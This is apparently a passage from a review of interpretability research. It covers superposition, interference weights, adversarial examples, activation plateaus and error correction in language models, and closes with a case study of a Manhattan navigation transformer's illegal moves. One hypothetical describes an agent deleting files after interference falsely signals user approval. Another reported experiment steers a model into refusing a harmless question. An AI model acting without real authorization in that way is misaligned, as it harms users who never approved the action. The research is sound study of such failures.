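It is uncertain how common helpful overlap is in language models. In one of the word networks, 522 of the most frequent words could be read reasonably well without a ReLU, but 4,073 others needed one to filter out interference. Prieto and colleagues found more helpful overlap when the layer was very narrow or when training penalised large weights. The penalty favours this overlap because filtering requires a total squared weight of about one per feature, while the correlated arrangement requires only about one per dimension. Their network ignores word order and only copies its input, so it cannot show how later computation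 would use these features.

### Interference weights

Feature overlap affects the connections between layers as well as the contents of a single layer. Researchers can calculate how strongly one feature drives another by multiplying the weight matrices between them. If either feature's layer is in superposition, the calculated connections include accidental ones as well as ones that help with the task. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call the accidental connections interference weights.

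The toy model is trained to copy 100 features to their own outputs through 20 dimensions, with each feature active on 2% of inputs. The task needs 100 of the 10,000 effective weights in $W^\top W$, and the other 9,900 connect different features. The note defines interference weights in two ways. One definition takes the difference between the actual weight and the ideal weight in a network with room for every feature, and the other measures how the loss changes when the weight is set to zero. Removing a real weight raises the loss, while removing an interference weight lowers it or leaves it about the same.

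Olah and colleagues trained the network twice with different random seeds, which changed the starting weights and the data sample, then plotted each weight in one network against the same weight in the other. The real weights were clearly positive in both. The interference weights were unrelated between the networks, so a connection could be positive in one and negative in the other. They had stopped training early because this better matched patterns that Anthropic researchers had seen in a small language model. With longer training, the real weights agreed perfectly, and the interference weights became more regular but still differed between the networks.

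If language models behave the same way, retraining with a different random seed should move interference errors to different inputs, while errors from learned associations should stay on the same inputs. The comparison would be expensive for a large model, and two networks can also learn similar arrangements of features.

In this simple network, the real weights are much larger than the interference weights, so an investigator could discard everything below a cutoff. A cutoff would work less well in the small language model, where the feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, had real and interference weights of similar size. Olah and colleagues reproduced this overlap in a toy network with 128 features in 16 dimensions that had to compute combinations of features instead of copying them. They found no version that kept all the properties they wanted when trained to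 convergence, so the overlap may partly reflect incomplete training.

Where real and interference weights overlap in size, telling them apart requires measuring their effects, and the number of weights grows with the square of the number of features. With ten million features in each of two layers, there are $10^{14}$ possible connections between the layers. Olah and colleagues tried measures that take less computation, such as how often a connection has an effect and how large that effect is on average. These measures were better at keeping the weights that reduce the loss most than at finding every real weight. A rarely used connection could therefore be especially easy to misclassify.

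When each feature was active on only one input in a thousand, the interference weights stayed below a fairly sharp upper limit. This fits the earlier argument about thresholds, since training should correct any overlap large enough to exceed the bias on its own, but not smaller overlaps that cause errors only in combination. In another network, the features belonged to two sets of 100, and no input contained features from both. Interference weights varied more between the sets than within them, and some between-set weights were very large and negative. An input that mixed the sets could therefore make the network miss features that it handles well when only one set is present.

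### Whether interference weights matter for alignment

Olah and colleagues tentatively suggest that alignment research can ignore interference weights, or at least that these weights matter much less than real ones. They regard interference weights as noise that either worsens the loss or doesn't improve it. Their suggestion is reasonable if the concern is a model that consistently pursues a harmful aim, since accidental connections that vary from one pair of features to the next are unlikely to add up to a sustained plan.

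They also write that the claim "warrants serious scrutiny" and that they are "not fully convinced" of it. They ask readers to treat the whole note like preliminary results a colleague describes at a lab meeting. They accept that the weights are real connections and may help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model fail.

One reason not to ignore interference weights is that an accidental failure can do as much damage as a deliberate one. Suppose interference activates a feature for "the user has approved this deletion" in an AI agent. The real weights downstream would respond as if the user had approved, and the agent might delete the files. An analysis that removed the interference weights would miss this failure, because the network it described would behave well on this input. The number of interference weights also matters. Even if they are far less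 important than real weights on average, the toy network had 99 of them for every real weight, and larger networks may have many more.

Whether this counts as an alignment problem depends on the definition. Leaving out the noise may be a useful simplification for describing a model's general tendencies, but it could leave out the cause of the rare failures that matter when estimating the chance of one disastrous action in a billion.

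### Inputs chosen to cause interference

Adversarial examples can test whether interference can become large enough to cause errors. The attacker may change an input by up to a fixed amount, often measured by the L2 norm of the change. Without superposition, the weights for reading out one feature are $(1, 0, 0, \dots)$. With superposition they are closer to $(1, \epsilon, -\epsilon, \epsilon, \dots)$, and an attacker can change every feature slightly so that the effects on the readout add up.

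Ignoring the ReLU, an attacker with budget $\eta$ can change a readout by up to $\eta$ times the norm of its weight vector. By the Welch calculation, the squared norms of all $n$ weight vectors add up to at least $n^2/m$, or an average of $n/m$ per feature. With five features per dimension, the largest squared error the attacker can cause, averaged over features, is therefore at least five times what it would be without superposition.

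Elhage and colleagues measured the vulnerability of trained toy models to adversarial perturbations, limiting each perturbation to 10% of the average input's length. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. They hesitated to say how much of the vulnerability of practical models comes from superposition, because there are other good explanations for it.

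Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) tested the mechanism more directly in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. Their inputs contain evidence for several classes, and the correct answer is the class with the most total evidence. The network has to pass this evidence through a layer with fewer dimensions than classes. The researchers can recalculate the correct answer after an attack, so they count only genuine errors.

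For this network, they proved that the small input change that most favours class $k$ over class $j$ alters each input number in proportion to the inner product of that number's direction with $w_k - w_j$, the difference between the directions that read out the two classes. They then ran a standard attack that repeatedly follows the slope of the loss and does not use this formula. The attack's changes had a cosine similarity with the predicted change of 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random changes had a similarity of zero.

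The controls strongly suggest that interference caused these errors. When the layer's width equaled the number of classes, the network learned perpendicular directions, and all 1,000 attacks at each tested size failed. With the width fixed, adding classes steadily reduced accuracy under attack. When the researchers forced one class to remain perpendicular to the others, attacks between the other classes did not change the evidence for that class.

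Attacks transferred between separately trained networks in 5% to 98% of cases, depending on how similar their feature arrangements were. When the data and a narrow layer force two networks into nearly the same arrangement, the same interference error can appear in both, so comparing random seeds may not distinguish it from a learned association.

Stevinson and colleagues found similar attack patterns in image classifiers with a narrow layer added before the output. They also found that a network can be vulnerable without superposition. They attacked a network that added numbers and took the remainder, using waves stored in perpendicular directions. Small changes to the input distorted the waves and produced wrong answers. A successful attack on a language model is therefore not by itself evidence of interference.

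### Robust training and the number of features

If superposition makes networks vulnerable to adversarial attacks, training them to resist attacks might reduce superposition. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) varied the sparsity of features in toy networks with 100 features and 20 neurons. Sparser features led to more superposition and more vulnerability, except for a dip where the features formed opposite pairs. They then trained new networks on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs. The new networks stored fewer features per dimension, and in one comparison between an original and a new network, the new one had about half the average interference. The new networks were also often more robust than their remaining superposition would predict, so the arrangement of features must matter as well as their number.

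Gorton and Lewis also studied a larger network, the image classifier ResNet18, using versions that other researchers had trained to resist attacks. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust versions more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. This evidence is indirect, because robust training could simplify the activations in other ways. Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition directly in ResNet18, so their evidence that superposition causes vulnerability comes only from the toy networks.

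In the last group of layers, ordinary images activated about 126 autoencoder features on average, while images altered by a strong multi-step attack activated about 351. This fits the expectation that interference errors occur mostly on inputs with many active features. But a weaker one-step attack raised the average only to 128, and extra active features could result from the error as well as cause it.

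Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) obtained conflicting results in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*. They trained sparse autoencoders on image classifiers and calculated each feature's share of the total activation. They used these shares to calculate an effective number of features, which equals the actual number if all shares are equal and is smaller if a few features account for most of the activation. Their measure of superposition is this effective number divided by the number of neurons.

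Robust training changed the number of effective features in both directions, up to doubling it with two classes and reducing it by up to 60% with ten. Wider networks tended to gain features, while narrow ones tended to lose them. In ResNet-18, early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while some deep layers ended up with four times as many. Bereska and colleagues conclude that robustness can improve with either more or less superposition, and that the causal link has yet to be established.

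The measures differ enough that both sets of results may be correct. A network could store more features and still be harder to attack if it arranged them better. The effective number is also a poor guide to rare failures, since it gives little weight to features that are seldom active. In one layer of the language model Pythia-70M, about 21,000 autoencoder features were active at some point, but the effective number was only 5,600. The uncounted features include the rare ones whose combinations training would hardly have tested.

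*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) proposes that robust training reduces superposition in toy models by making the network drop features that an attacker can easily overwrite. Elimadi multiplied the strengths of 30 features by 6 and those of the other 70 by 0.2, then trained the 20-neuron network with and without attacks. The network trained with attacks dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels, while the one trained without them kept all 100 features at the two highest levels.

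This result may depend largely on the choice of strengths. The attacks changed inputs by 10% of their average length, or roughly 1, while a weak feature never exceeded 0.2. An attack could therefore overwhelm any weak feature, so storing one would have helped the network little. If robust training worked the same way in a deployed model, it might prevent some rare false activations but make the model routinely miss faint details, so the total number of errors might not fall.

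### Worst cases and ordinary inputs

An attack shows that at least one nearby input makes a network fail, but the failure rate in deployment also depends on how often users send such inputs. For two features in opposite directions, the worst case is the loss of both, however often they occur. The failure rate is one in a hundred if each feature occurs independently on one input in ten, but one in a trillion if each occurs on one in a million, even though the network's weights could be identical in both cases.

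Attackers can also search for the change that moves a readout most. In the calculation above, the best attack changes a readout by $\eta\sqrt{n/m}$. A random change of the same size moves it with a standard deviation of $\eta/\sqrt m$, so the best attack is $\sqrt n$ times as strong as a typical random change. With 100 features, that ratio is ten, and the chance that a random change moves a given readout even half as far as the best attack is about one in 20 million. With a million features, the ratio is a thousand.

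Ordinary queries also differ from random changes because their features come in related groups, which can make large interference more or less frequent than this calculation suggests. Most queries activate only a few of the stored features, while an attack can use all of them. In the sparsest toy networks of Gorton and Lewis, each feature was active on one input in ten, so the chance of an ordinary input with all 100 active was $10^{-100}$. Stevinson and colleagues likewise argue that sparsity keeps interference manageable on natural inputs, but that an attacker can create combinations that "natural data never produces".

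Users of a large service, some of them attackers, produce combinations of features that were absent from the training data. How often these combinations cause failures depends on both the network and its users. Researchers could measure this in toy models by generating billions of artificial inputs and counting the failures, but the experiments described here mainly measured average error and the success of attacks. For language models, nobody knows the true features or the full distribution of queries, so researchers cannot calculate a failure rate from attack results.

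## Perturbation experiments on language models

Researchers can disturb a language model's activations and measure how much of the disturbance reaches the later layers. They do this because they can't follow natural interference through a model whose true features are unknown. In most of these experiments, small disturbances nearly vanish and large ones get through, as Hänni and colleagues' theory of error correction predicts.

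### Activation plateaus

The experiments change a transformer's residual stream, which holds a vector for each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. At an early layer, the experimenter replaces the vector at one position with an altered version, then lets the remaining layers run as usual.

In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) perturbed activations in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. They took ten-token passages of web text and rotated the last token's activation vector toward random directions, keeping its length fixed. The model's output probabilities barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees, then changed quickly. The initial range with little change is called an activation plateau. When they started from artificial vectors with the same mean and covariance as real ones, the output changed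 immediately.

A rotation of 40 degrees is a large disturbance. In the earlier example, with 100 active features of strength 1 in 10,000 dimensions, the vector has a length of about 10. The rotation reduces its component along the original direction to 77% of that length and adds a component of length 6.4 in a new direction. If the new direction is random, each feature's readout shifts by only about 0.064, far below the thresholds considered earlier. If it is the direction of a single absent feature, that feature's readout rises by 6.4, more than six times the strength of an active feature. Heimersheim and Mendel's explanation for the plateau is that a random push spreads over so many features that none crosses its threshold.

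Natural interference should behave the same way. Later layers should suppress many small activation errors, but a false activation at nearly full strength would probably persist through them. This should make errors less frequent without making the remaining ones less severe, as rounding does in Hänni and colleagues' design.

### How the layers produce plateaus

In *Activation Plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) gradually moved GPT-2 Large's activations from those for "The house was big" to those for "The house was in". The output stayed close to the first sentence's, jumped, and then stayed close to the second's. With each successive layer, these plateaus became flatter and the jump became sharper. To find the source of the plateaus, they froze the outputs of the attention blocks, which move information between token positions, and the plateaus remained. Freezing the outputs of the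 MLP blocks, which process each position separately, removed the plateaus.

Small corrections in each layer can compound into a strong one. If each of 30 layers shrank a disturbance by 10%, only about 4% of it would remain at the end, whereas if each layer enlarged it by 10%, it would grow to about 17 times its original size. Shinkle and Heimersheim also found that plateaus are weaker when fewer layers lie between the disturbance and the measurement. Interference that arises late in the network may therefore be more likely to reach the output.

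Training seems to produce plateaus. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski et al., 2024) found none in randomly initialised models. In the OLMo and Qwen2 families, the boundaries between plateaus became sharper with more training and with model size, up to 7 billion parameters. The paper reports similar results in several other families but not in Gemma, although later work found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B.

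Models may be least protected against disturbances that push an activation toward a similar meaning. When Janiak and colleagues moved the activations of a small Qwen2 model between prompts ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed steadily, with no flat stretch. A disturbance that pushes one drug toward a similar drug might likewise change the output steadily, while one that pushes a drug toward a dog breed would have to cross a boundary first. Users are also least likely to notice errors that confuse similar things.

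Error correction within a model can also make an error persist. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) studied Llama, OLMo and Qwen models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They describe the activation space as a cluster of basins, regions toward which the layers pull nearby activations. In one demonstration, they asked a Llama model why the sky is blue and pushed the activation at the first position of its reply into the basin associated with refusals. The model refused to answer, and the activations at later positions stayed in that basin without further pushes. Because the push was strong, the demonstration does not show that natural interference has the same effect.

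Some correction seems to work without a threshold. According to *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026), a layer often cancels a roughly constant fraction of what the previous layer added. This would shrink both large and small disturbances without removing either completely, and it would also weaken correct contributions.

Tiny disturbances usually vanish, but not always. Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, changed the inputs of two language models by amounts comparable to rounding errors. Most of these changes had no measurable effect, but a few caused sudden jumps in the final activations. The jumps were small and mattered mainly when the two most likely next tokens were almost tied. Near an artificially created tie, the most likely token differed in about 16% of pairs of neighbouring test points. Correction may therefore fail to protect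 an answer when the top tokens are nearly tied, even if the interference is far too small to cause a false activation.

### An objection to the plateau evidence

Lawrence Chan, one of Hänni's co-authors, argued in a comment on Heimersheim and Mendel's report that plateaus don't require superposition. A model that performs well has to give similar answers to slightly different versions of the same input, so its outputs must be stable around real activations. If the model reads information along particular directions, a random perturbation will barely change the activation along any of them, because most directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular.

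Heimersheim accepted that the results do not distinguish superposition from its absence, but replied that Chan's argument explains why a model should be stable without explaining the mechanism that makes it stable. A mechanism that suppresses small disturbances would also suppress small interference, even if training developed it for another reason. But Chan's objection does mean that plateaus alone are weak evidence that language models have much interference to correct.

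### Feature-specific error correction

A more specific prediction is that a network computing in superposition should respond more strongly to a push along one feature's direction than to an equally large push spread over several. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested for this property, which they call feature-specific error correction, in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*.

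The researchers built most of their candidate feature directions from contrasting prompts. For gender, they took at least 30 pairs such as "He ran home" and "She ran home" and averaged the difference in activations. They made 33 directions this way: 14 for concepts such as wealth, tense and honesty, 10 for natural languages and 9 for programming languages. They then formed 318 pairs of directions that overlapped by less than 0.1.

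In the main experiment, they took the residual stream vector $a$ at the last token of a five-token prompt, in layer 2, and rotated it by an angle $\alpha$:

$$a(\alpha) = \cos\alpha \; a + \sin\alpha \,\lVert a\rVert\, \hat d .$$

Here $\hat d$ is the part of the chosen direction perpendicular to $a$, scaled to length 1. The rotation keeps the vector's length fixed, so differences in length can't explain the results. They ran the remaining layers and measured how far the vector in the second-to-last layer had moved, taking the median over 30 prompts. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest rotation at which this distance exceeds a threshold. For each pair of directions, the threshold was half the largest distance that both directions could reach.

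They repeated the measurement for mixtures of the two directions, $\cos\varphi\,\hat d_1 + \sin\varphi\,\hat d_2$. If the separate directions break the plateau at angles $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$, the model they fitted predicts that a mixture breaks it at the angle $\alpha$ for which

$$\left(\frac{\sin\alpha\,\cos\varphi}{\sin\alpha_1}\right)^p + \left(\frac{\sin\alpha\,\sin\varphi}{\sin\alpha_2}\right)^p = 1 .$$

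The exponent $p$ measures how much larger a push must be to break the plateau when it mixes two directions than when it follows only one. Suppose the two directions are equally sensitive and the mixture is even. With $p = 2$, the mixed push must be exactly as large as a push in either direction alone, because the squares of its two components add up to the square of its length. With $p = 3$, it must be 12% larger. As $p$ grows without limit, this figure approaches 41%, and in that limit the plateau breaks only when one component reaches its own threshold.

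### Why the exponent has to exceed 2

The equation comes from a model in which the response to a push $v$ depends only on the sum $\sum_i w_i\,|\langle f_i, v\rangle|^p$, where $f_i$ are the feature directions and $w_i$ their sensitivities. With $p = 2$, this sum is a quadratic form, whose matrix has only as many independent axes as the layer has dimensions. If the matrix's values along these axes are all equal, the model responds equally to every direction. If they differ, some mixtures of the most sensitive features cause a stronger response than the least sensitive feature. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim conclude that with $p = 2$ the model cannot respond more strongly to every feature than to mixtures of features, especially when there are more features than dimensions.

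The earlier example shows how a higher exponent helps. It has a million equally sensitive features with random directions in 10,000 dimensions. When a push of length 1 is along one of these features, that feature adds 1 to the sum. Every other feature overlaps slightly with the push and also contributes, by an amount that depends heavily on the exponent. A push in a random direction produces only the contributions from small overlaps.

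| Exponent $p$ | Push along a feature | Push in a random direction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 101 | 100 |
| 2.3 | 29 | 28 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.03 |

At $p = 2$, the many small overlaps together outweigh the feature. Higher powers shrink small numbers much more than large ones, so at $p = 4$ the feature accounts for almost the whole response.

### Results in six models

The main results come from Gemma-2-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model from Google. Besides contrastive directions, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested the most active directions of a sparse autoencoder and MELBO directions, which an optimiser chooses for their large effect on later layers. Their three controls were random directions, the directions along which activations vary most, and average differences between unrelated prompts. The last control is the strictest because it uses the same procedure as the contrastive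 directions but without a shared concept.

| Directions | Mean exponent (95% interval) | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) | 2.30 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) | 2.19 |
| MELBO | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) | 2.16 |
| Differences between unrelated prompts | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) | 2.02 |
| Directions of greatest variation | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) | 1.97 |
| Random | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) | 2.02 |

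The contrastive result held in five more models: Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Yi-1.5-9B. It also held when the researchers changed the layers, the threshold, the source of the text or the measure of the response. Across all these variations, the mean exponent stayed between 2.24 and 2.63. When they rotated the contrastive directions gradually toward random ones, the exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2. The evidence for MELBO directions is weaker because the interval for their exponent almost reaches 2.

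The difference from the controls is clear, but the effect is small. At $p = 2.3$, an even mixture of two directions needs a push only about 5% larger than either direction alone. In the calculation above, with the same exponent and a million features, a push along a feature would hardly differ from a random push. It would produce at least twice the sum of a random push only if there were about 35,000 features or fewer.

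Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that the true exponent is probably higher, because a contrastive direction only approximates the feature that the model uses. They checked this in a toy network that removes noise from its input and has 4 to 16 times as many features as neurons. The exponent was between 3 and 3.4 along the network's true feature directions. It fell to between 2.3 and 2.6, about the value in the language models, along directions tilted to a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the true ones.

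The toy network shows that the method can detect error correction where it exists and that misaligned directions lower the exponent. It is weaker evidence about language models because its design makes error correction likely. Its weights are random, with only their overall scale adjusted by the researchers, and its activation function strongly suppresses small values.

### What the experiments leave open

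A high exponent does not prove that a direction is a feature. In preliminary work, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions that maximise the exponent and found some that did not otherwise behave like features. Candidate directions also behave differently in different tests. In an earlier study, *Finding features in transformers* (2026), contrastive directions broke the plateau at much smaller angles than random ones, but sparse autoencoder directions mostly behaved like random ones. The later study selected autoencoder features differently and compared them with mixtures of those features, so the two results can both be right. Together, though, they make it harder to say which directions a model uses.

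Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge other explanations for the plateaus. Plateaus may reflect a general robustness unrelated to superposition, or the layers may pull activations back toward a curved surface on which real activations lie, without treating features separately. In a post about the paper, they write that they "cannot directly show that computation in superposition happens".

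The choice of inputs is a larger limitation for studying rare failures. The main experiments used five-token prompts and perturbed layer 2, with further tests at layers 5, 10 and 20. A long conversation with attached documents may have many more active features, and a smaller perturbation may then be enough to leave the plateau. The median over 30 prompts also doesn't show how weak the correction is on the worst prompts. If the plateau were missing on one prompt in a million, these measurements would almost certainly look the same.

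None of the studies measured how often correction fails in normal use. That rate depends on the width of the plateau on each input and the size of the natural interference. The experiments measured plateau width on a small number of inputs, and the researchers set the size of the disturbance themselves.

### Overlaps that different models share

Natural interference would be more likely to break a plateau if some unrelated features had strongly overlapping directions. In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) looked for such pairs in two small language models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small. They estimated the features with sparse autoencoders, used automatically generated descriptions to judge whether two features were related, and measured overlap by the cosine between the two features' directions.

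Pushing activations along one feature shifted the model's next-token predictions toward an unrelated feature that overlapped with it. Larger overlaps generally led to larger shifts. Geometry partly explains this, since a one-unit push along a feature also moves the activations 0.4 units along any feature whose overlap with it is 0.4. It is more surprising that unrelated features overlap this much. In GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions, overlaps between random directions have a standard deviation of about 0.036. An overlap of 0.4 is eleven times that, too large to expect even once by chance among the roughly 540 million pairs of autoencoder features in a layer.

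The two models also shared many of these pairs. Gong and colleagues then tested whether the shared pairs could predict the behaviour of larger models, including Llama-3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Gemma-2 with 9 billion. In some categories, text associated with an overlapping feature shifted predictions by up to six percentage points more than random text did. In others, such as colours, it had no clear effect. Gong and colleagues wrote in a conference summary that superposition "is NOT random", and this partial transfer suggests that some overlap is systematic.

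Some of the overlapping features may be related. Two AI models judged about 459,000 of the shared pairs, and at least one of them found a plausible connection in 27.7% of cases. Some connections were easy to miss. One pair linked playing cards with economic research, apparently because an economist is called Card. Neither judge found a connection between Beethoven and expressions of frustration, but Gong and colleagues suggest that texts about his deafness might explain that pair. Mistakes caused by such overlaps would be closer to learned associations, like the one between "December" and "Christmas". The autoencoders could also have created some of the pairs, since autoencoders with different settings find different features in the same model.

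If different models share accidental overlaps between features, comparing models trained from different random seeds may fail to identify interference errors, as in some toy networks. A user who asked a second company's model might then get the same wrong answer.

### Which disturbances are likely to get through

Plateaus and shared overlaps are compatible because plateaus protect best against a disturbance spread over many features, whereas a strong overlap concentrates the disturbance on one feature, where the correction appears to be weaker. Gong and colleagues also chose internal pushes strong enough to have a clear effect but too weak to make the text incoherent, so their results do not show that interference of natural size overcomes the correction.

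Language models seem fairly good at suppressing small perturbations to their activations, so interference errors are more likely to come from a few large overlaps between feature directions than from many small overlaps that add up by chance. In the earlier example with 100 active features and a threshold of 0.8, an overlap of 0.4 with one active feature would cause a false activation at about one in 30,000 of the positions where that feature is active.

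If that feature is common, the error would occur often enough for tests to find it and for training to reduce it. The error could remain hidden only if the feature is rare or if the error usually has no effect on the answer. To find out whether this happens, researchers need a trained network in which they can check both the internal features and whether each output is correct.

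## A navigation model whose illegal moves were traced to interference

TaxiGPT, a transformer trained on routes through Manhattan, meets both conditions. A street map shows whether each of its moves is possible. Researchers also know which features to look for, because a model that navigates has to keep track of where the taxi is.

### An apparently incoherent map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets. Each training route consists of an origin, a destination, a list of compass-direction moves and an end token. They trained transformers on these routes without giving them the map. The one now called TaxiGPT has 48 layers and 1,600 dimensions, and it learned from 91 million random walks through the city.

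On routes like those in training, nearly all of the model's most likely next moves were legal, meaning that a street led that way. A linear probe, a simple readout fitted to the activations, identified the current intersection 99% of the time. But when Vafa and colleagues asked for routes between random intersections, about 20% were invalid. They then used an algorithm to draw the map that 6,400 such routes implied, adding false streets only where a route required them. This map contained many streets that ran in impossible directions or crossed over others.

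As a control, they inserted random wrong moves into valid routes until the share of invalid routes matched the model's. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real Manhattan. They concluded that the model had an incoherent map, not a correct one that it occasionally misread.

### The map inside the model

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found an accurate map in the same model's activations. To get a feature direction for each of 4,516 intersections, they averaged the residual stream over many visits to that intersection and subtracted the overall average. On new rides, matching an activation to the nearest intersection average gave the taxi's true position 99.7% of the time.

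The model also uses these directions to choose its moves. In one test, the taxi was one move from its destination. At layer 11, the researchers subtracted the direction for the taxi's true intersection and added the direction for another intersection, from which a different move led to the same destination. The model then chose the move that suited the new position in 93% of 200 cases, compared with 8% when the edit used random intersections and 0% without the edit. Further probes predicted with 89% accuracy which intersection each move would lead to, even for starting points left out of the fitting.

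A separate two-dimensional signal, which Beckmann and colleagues call the goal compass, represents the direction of the destination. When they removed it, the share of rides that reached distant destinations fell from 94% to 23%, but at least 99.5% of moves were still legal, so the illegal moves had to come from a source other than the compass.

The 4,516 intersection directions overlap heavily. The layer has 1,600 dimensions, but 244 of them hold 90% of the variation among the directions, or about 18 features per dimension. On average, an intersection's direction has an overlap of 0.67 with its closest neighbour in activation space, whereas overlaps between random directions in 244 dimensions would have a standard deviation of about 0.06.

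### How a weak signal becomes an illegal move

In the toy models, failures occurred when two features that shared a dimension were present together. This can't happen to the intersection features, because the taxi is only ever in one place. Beckmann and colleagues describe a different sequence:

1. The signal for the true position weakens. This happens mostly when the destination is far away. When the researchers changed only the destination in 800 partly completed rides, from a near one to a far one, the signal fell in 86.5% of cases. They do not know why.
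2. Other activity in the dimensions that hold positions, which they call noise, becomes large compared with the signal.
3. A wrong intersection becomes active, often one whose direction overlaps with that of the true one.
4. Later layers raise the probability of moves that are legal at the wrong intersection, and some of these are impossible at the true one.

A rough calculation shows how much the overlap raises the chance that noise will lift a neighbour's signal to the level of the true one. In one sample of rides, the true signal was typically about 430 and the noise about 51, in the units of the activations. A neighbour with an overlap of 0.67 already receives two-thirds of the true signal, so noise has to supply only the remaining third, which is about 143, or 2.8 times the typical noise. If the noise is normally distributed, this happens about once in 400 times for a given neighbour.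 If the signal falls by half, it happens once in 12 times. If the directions were perpendicular, the noise would have to match the whole of the halved signal, which would happen about once in 80,000 times.

The source of the noise is less clear. Beckmann and colleagues found that it was spread across the map, only slightly concentrated near the taxi, and that most of it changed from one visit to the next. They did not trace it to particular features. Interference explains why a weak signal turns into a specific wrong position, but it may not explain why the signal weakened or account for all of the noise.

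### What went wrong in each illegal move

For their stress test, Beckmann and colleagues generated 20,000 rides between intersections chosen the same way as Vafa and colleagues' random pairs. Of these rides, 8.5% contained at least one illegal move. The earlier figure of 20% is higher, apparently because it also includes rides that ended in the wrong place. In a separate sample of 3,000 long rides, 80% ended at the destination, 13% stopped elsewhere or ran out of moves, and 7% left the map.

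The researchers classified 1,681 illegal moves by the activations just before them.

| Type | Share | State of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Full corruption | 28.7% | The most active intersection is wrong and overlaps little with the true one (0.2 or less) |
| Fatal slip | 24.7% | The most active intersection is wrong and overlaps with the true one by more than 0.2 |
| Silent slip | 23.9% | The true intersection is the most active, but another strongly active one permits the illegal move |
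| Give-up | 16.2% | A signal for stopping short of the destination is active |
| Unlucky draw | 6.0% | All illegal moves together had a probability below 0.1% |
| Unclassified | 0.5% | None of the above |

Beckmann and colleagues place full corruption outside the superposition regime because the wrong intersection overlaps too little with the true one for the true signal to have done much to activate it. This leaves fatal and silent slips, which make up 49% of the illegal moves, as probable interference errors. The 0.2 boundary between fatal slips and full corruption is a choice, and moving it would reclassify some cases.

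The evidence for silent slips is weaker than for fatal ones. An illegal move counts as a silent slip only if it is legal at at least one of the dozen or so most active wrong intersections. But the move is legal at a random intersection 32% of the time, so a dozen random intersections would nearly always include one where it is legal. A better comparison uses only the most active wrong intersection, where the move was legal in 55% of silent slips. That is clearly more than 32%, but many of the matches could still be coincidences.

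Full corruption was more common under harsher conditions. In a test with detours, the researchers three-quarters of the time replaced the model's choice with the legal move to which it gave the lowest probability, as long as the destination could still be reached. About a quarter of these rides ended in an illegal move. Full corruption accounted for 49% of the failures, and fatal and silent slips together accounted for 42%.

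### Changing the position signal

These categories only describe what was active at the time, so Beckmann and colleagues also tested whether changing the activations would change the moves. They edited layer 18 just before an illegal move, either removing the position noise while keeping the true signal or raising the true signal to a normal level. In the detour test, each edit lowered the probability of illegal moves in every category. Random edits of the same size removed at most 9% of that probability.

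They could also cause illegal moves. In 400 healthy states late in a ride, they pushed the activations toward a wrong intersection that was already slightly active. The model's top choice became illegal in 18%, 42% or 48% of cases, depending on the strength of the push. Every one of these moves would have been legal at the intersection they had pushed toward. Pushes toward the true intersection caused no illegal moves, while pushes in random directions caused illegal moves in up to 12% of cases.

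In a final experiment, the researchers added the true intersection's direction at layer 11 after every move, and the share of stress rides with an illegal move fell from 8.5% to 2.7%. An investigator could in principle use such edits to test a suspected cause of an incident, though here the researchers always knew which direction to add.

The edits show convincingly that a disturbed position signal causes most of the illegal moves. They are weaker evidence that overlap causes the disturbance, because restoring a weak signal should help regardless of what weakened it. The same edits also worked on full corruption, which the researchers do not attribute to superposition. The best evidence for interference is that many of the wrong intersections overlap strongly with the true one, and that pushing toward a wrong intersection produces the moves that are legal there.

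These results also suggest why the earlier control was misleading. The control inserted random wrong moves but left the rest of each route correct. When the model itself makes an error, it may continue from the wrong intersection, which would produce a run of impossible moves and more false streets. A model that has a good map but tracks its position unreliably could therefore appear to have no coherent map.

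### Why ordinary rides seldom fail

Journeys in the stress test are unusually long, with a median distance from origin to destination of 32 moves, compared with 9 in routes like those used for training. As a result, the taxi is often still far from its destination late in a ride. States with at least 60 moves behind them and at least 20 still to go make up 0.1% of the states in ordinary rides and 5.4% of those in the stress test. These states account for 57% of the stress test's illegal moves, so an illegal move is about 24 times as likely in one of them as in any other state.

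This region alone does not explain why the model makes fewer illegal moves on ordinary rides. If ordinary rides had the stress test's error rates inside and outside the region, the model would still make nearly half as many illegal moves per step on them as in the stress test. Distance to the destination also matters elsewhere. In another experiment, Beckmann and colleagues kept 60 pairs of 12-move routes fixed and changed only the destination. As the model continued the routes, it made 0.06 illegal moves per thousand when the destination was up to 4 moves away and 9.2 per thousand, about 150 times as many, when it was more than 60 moves away.

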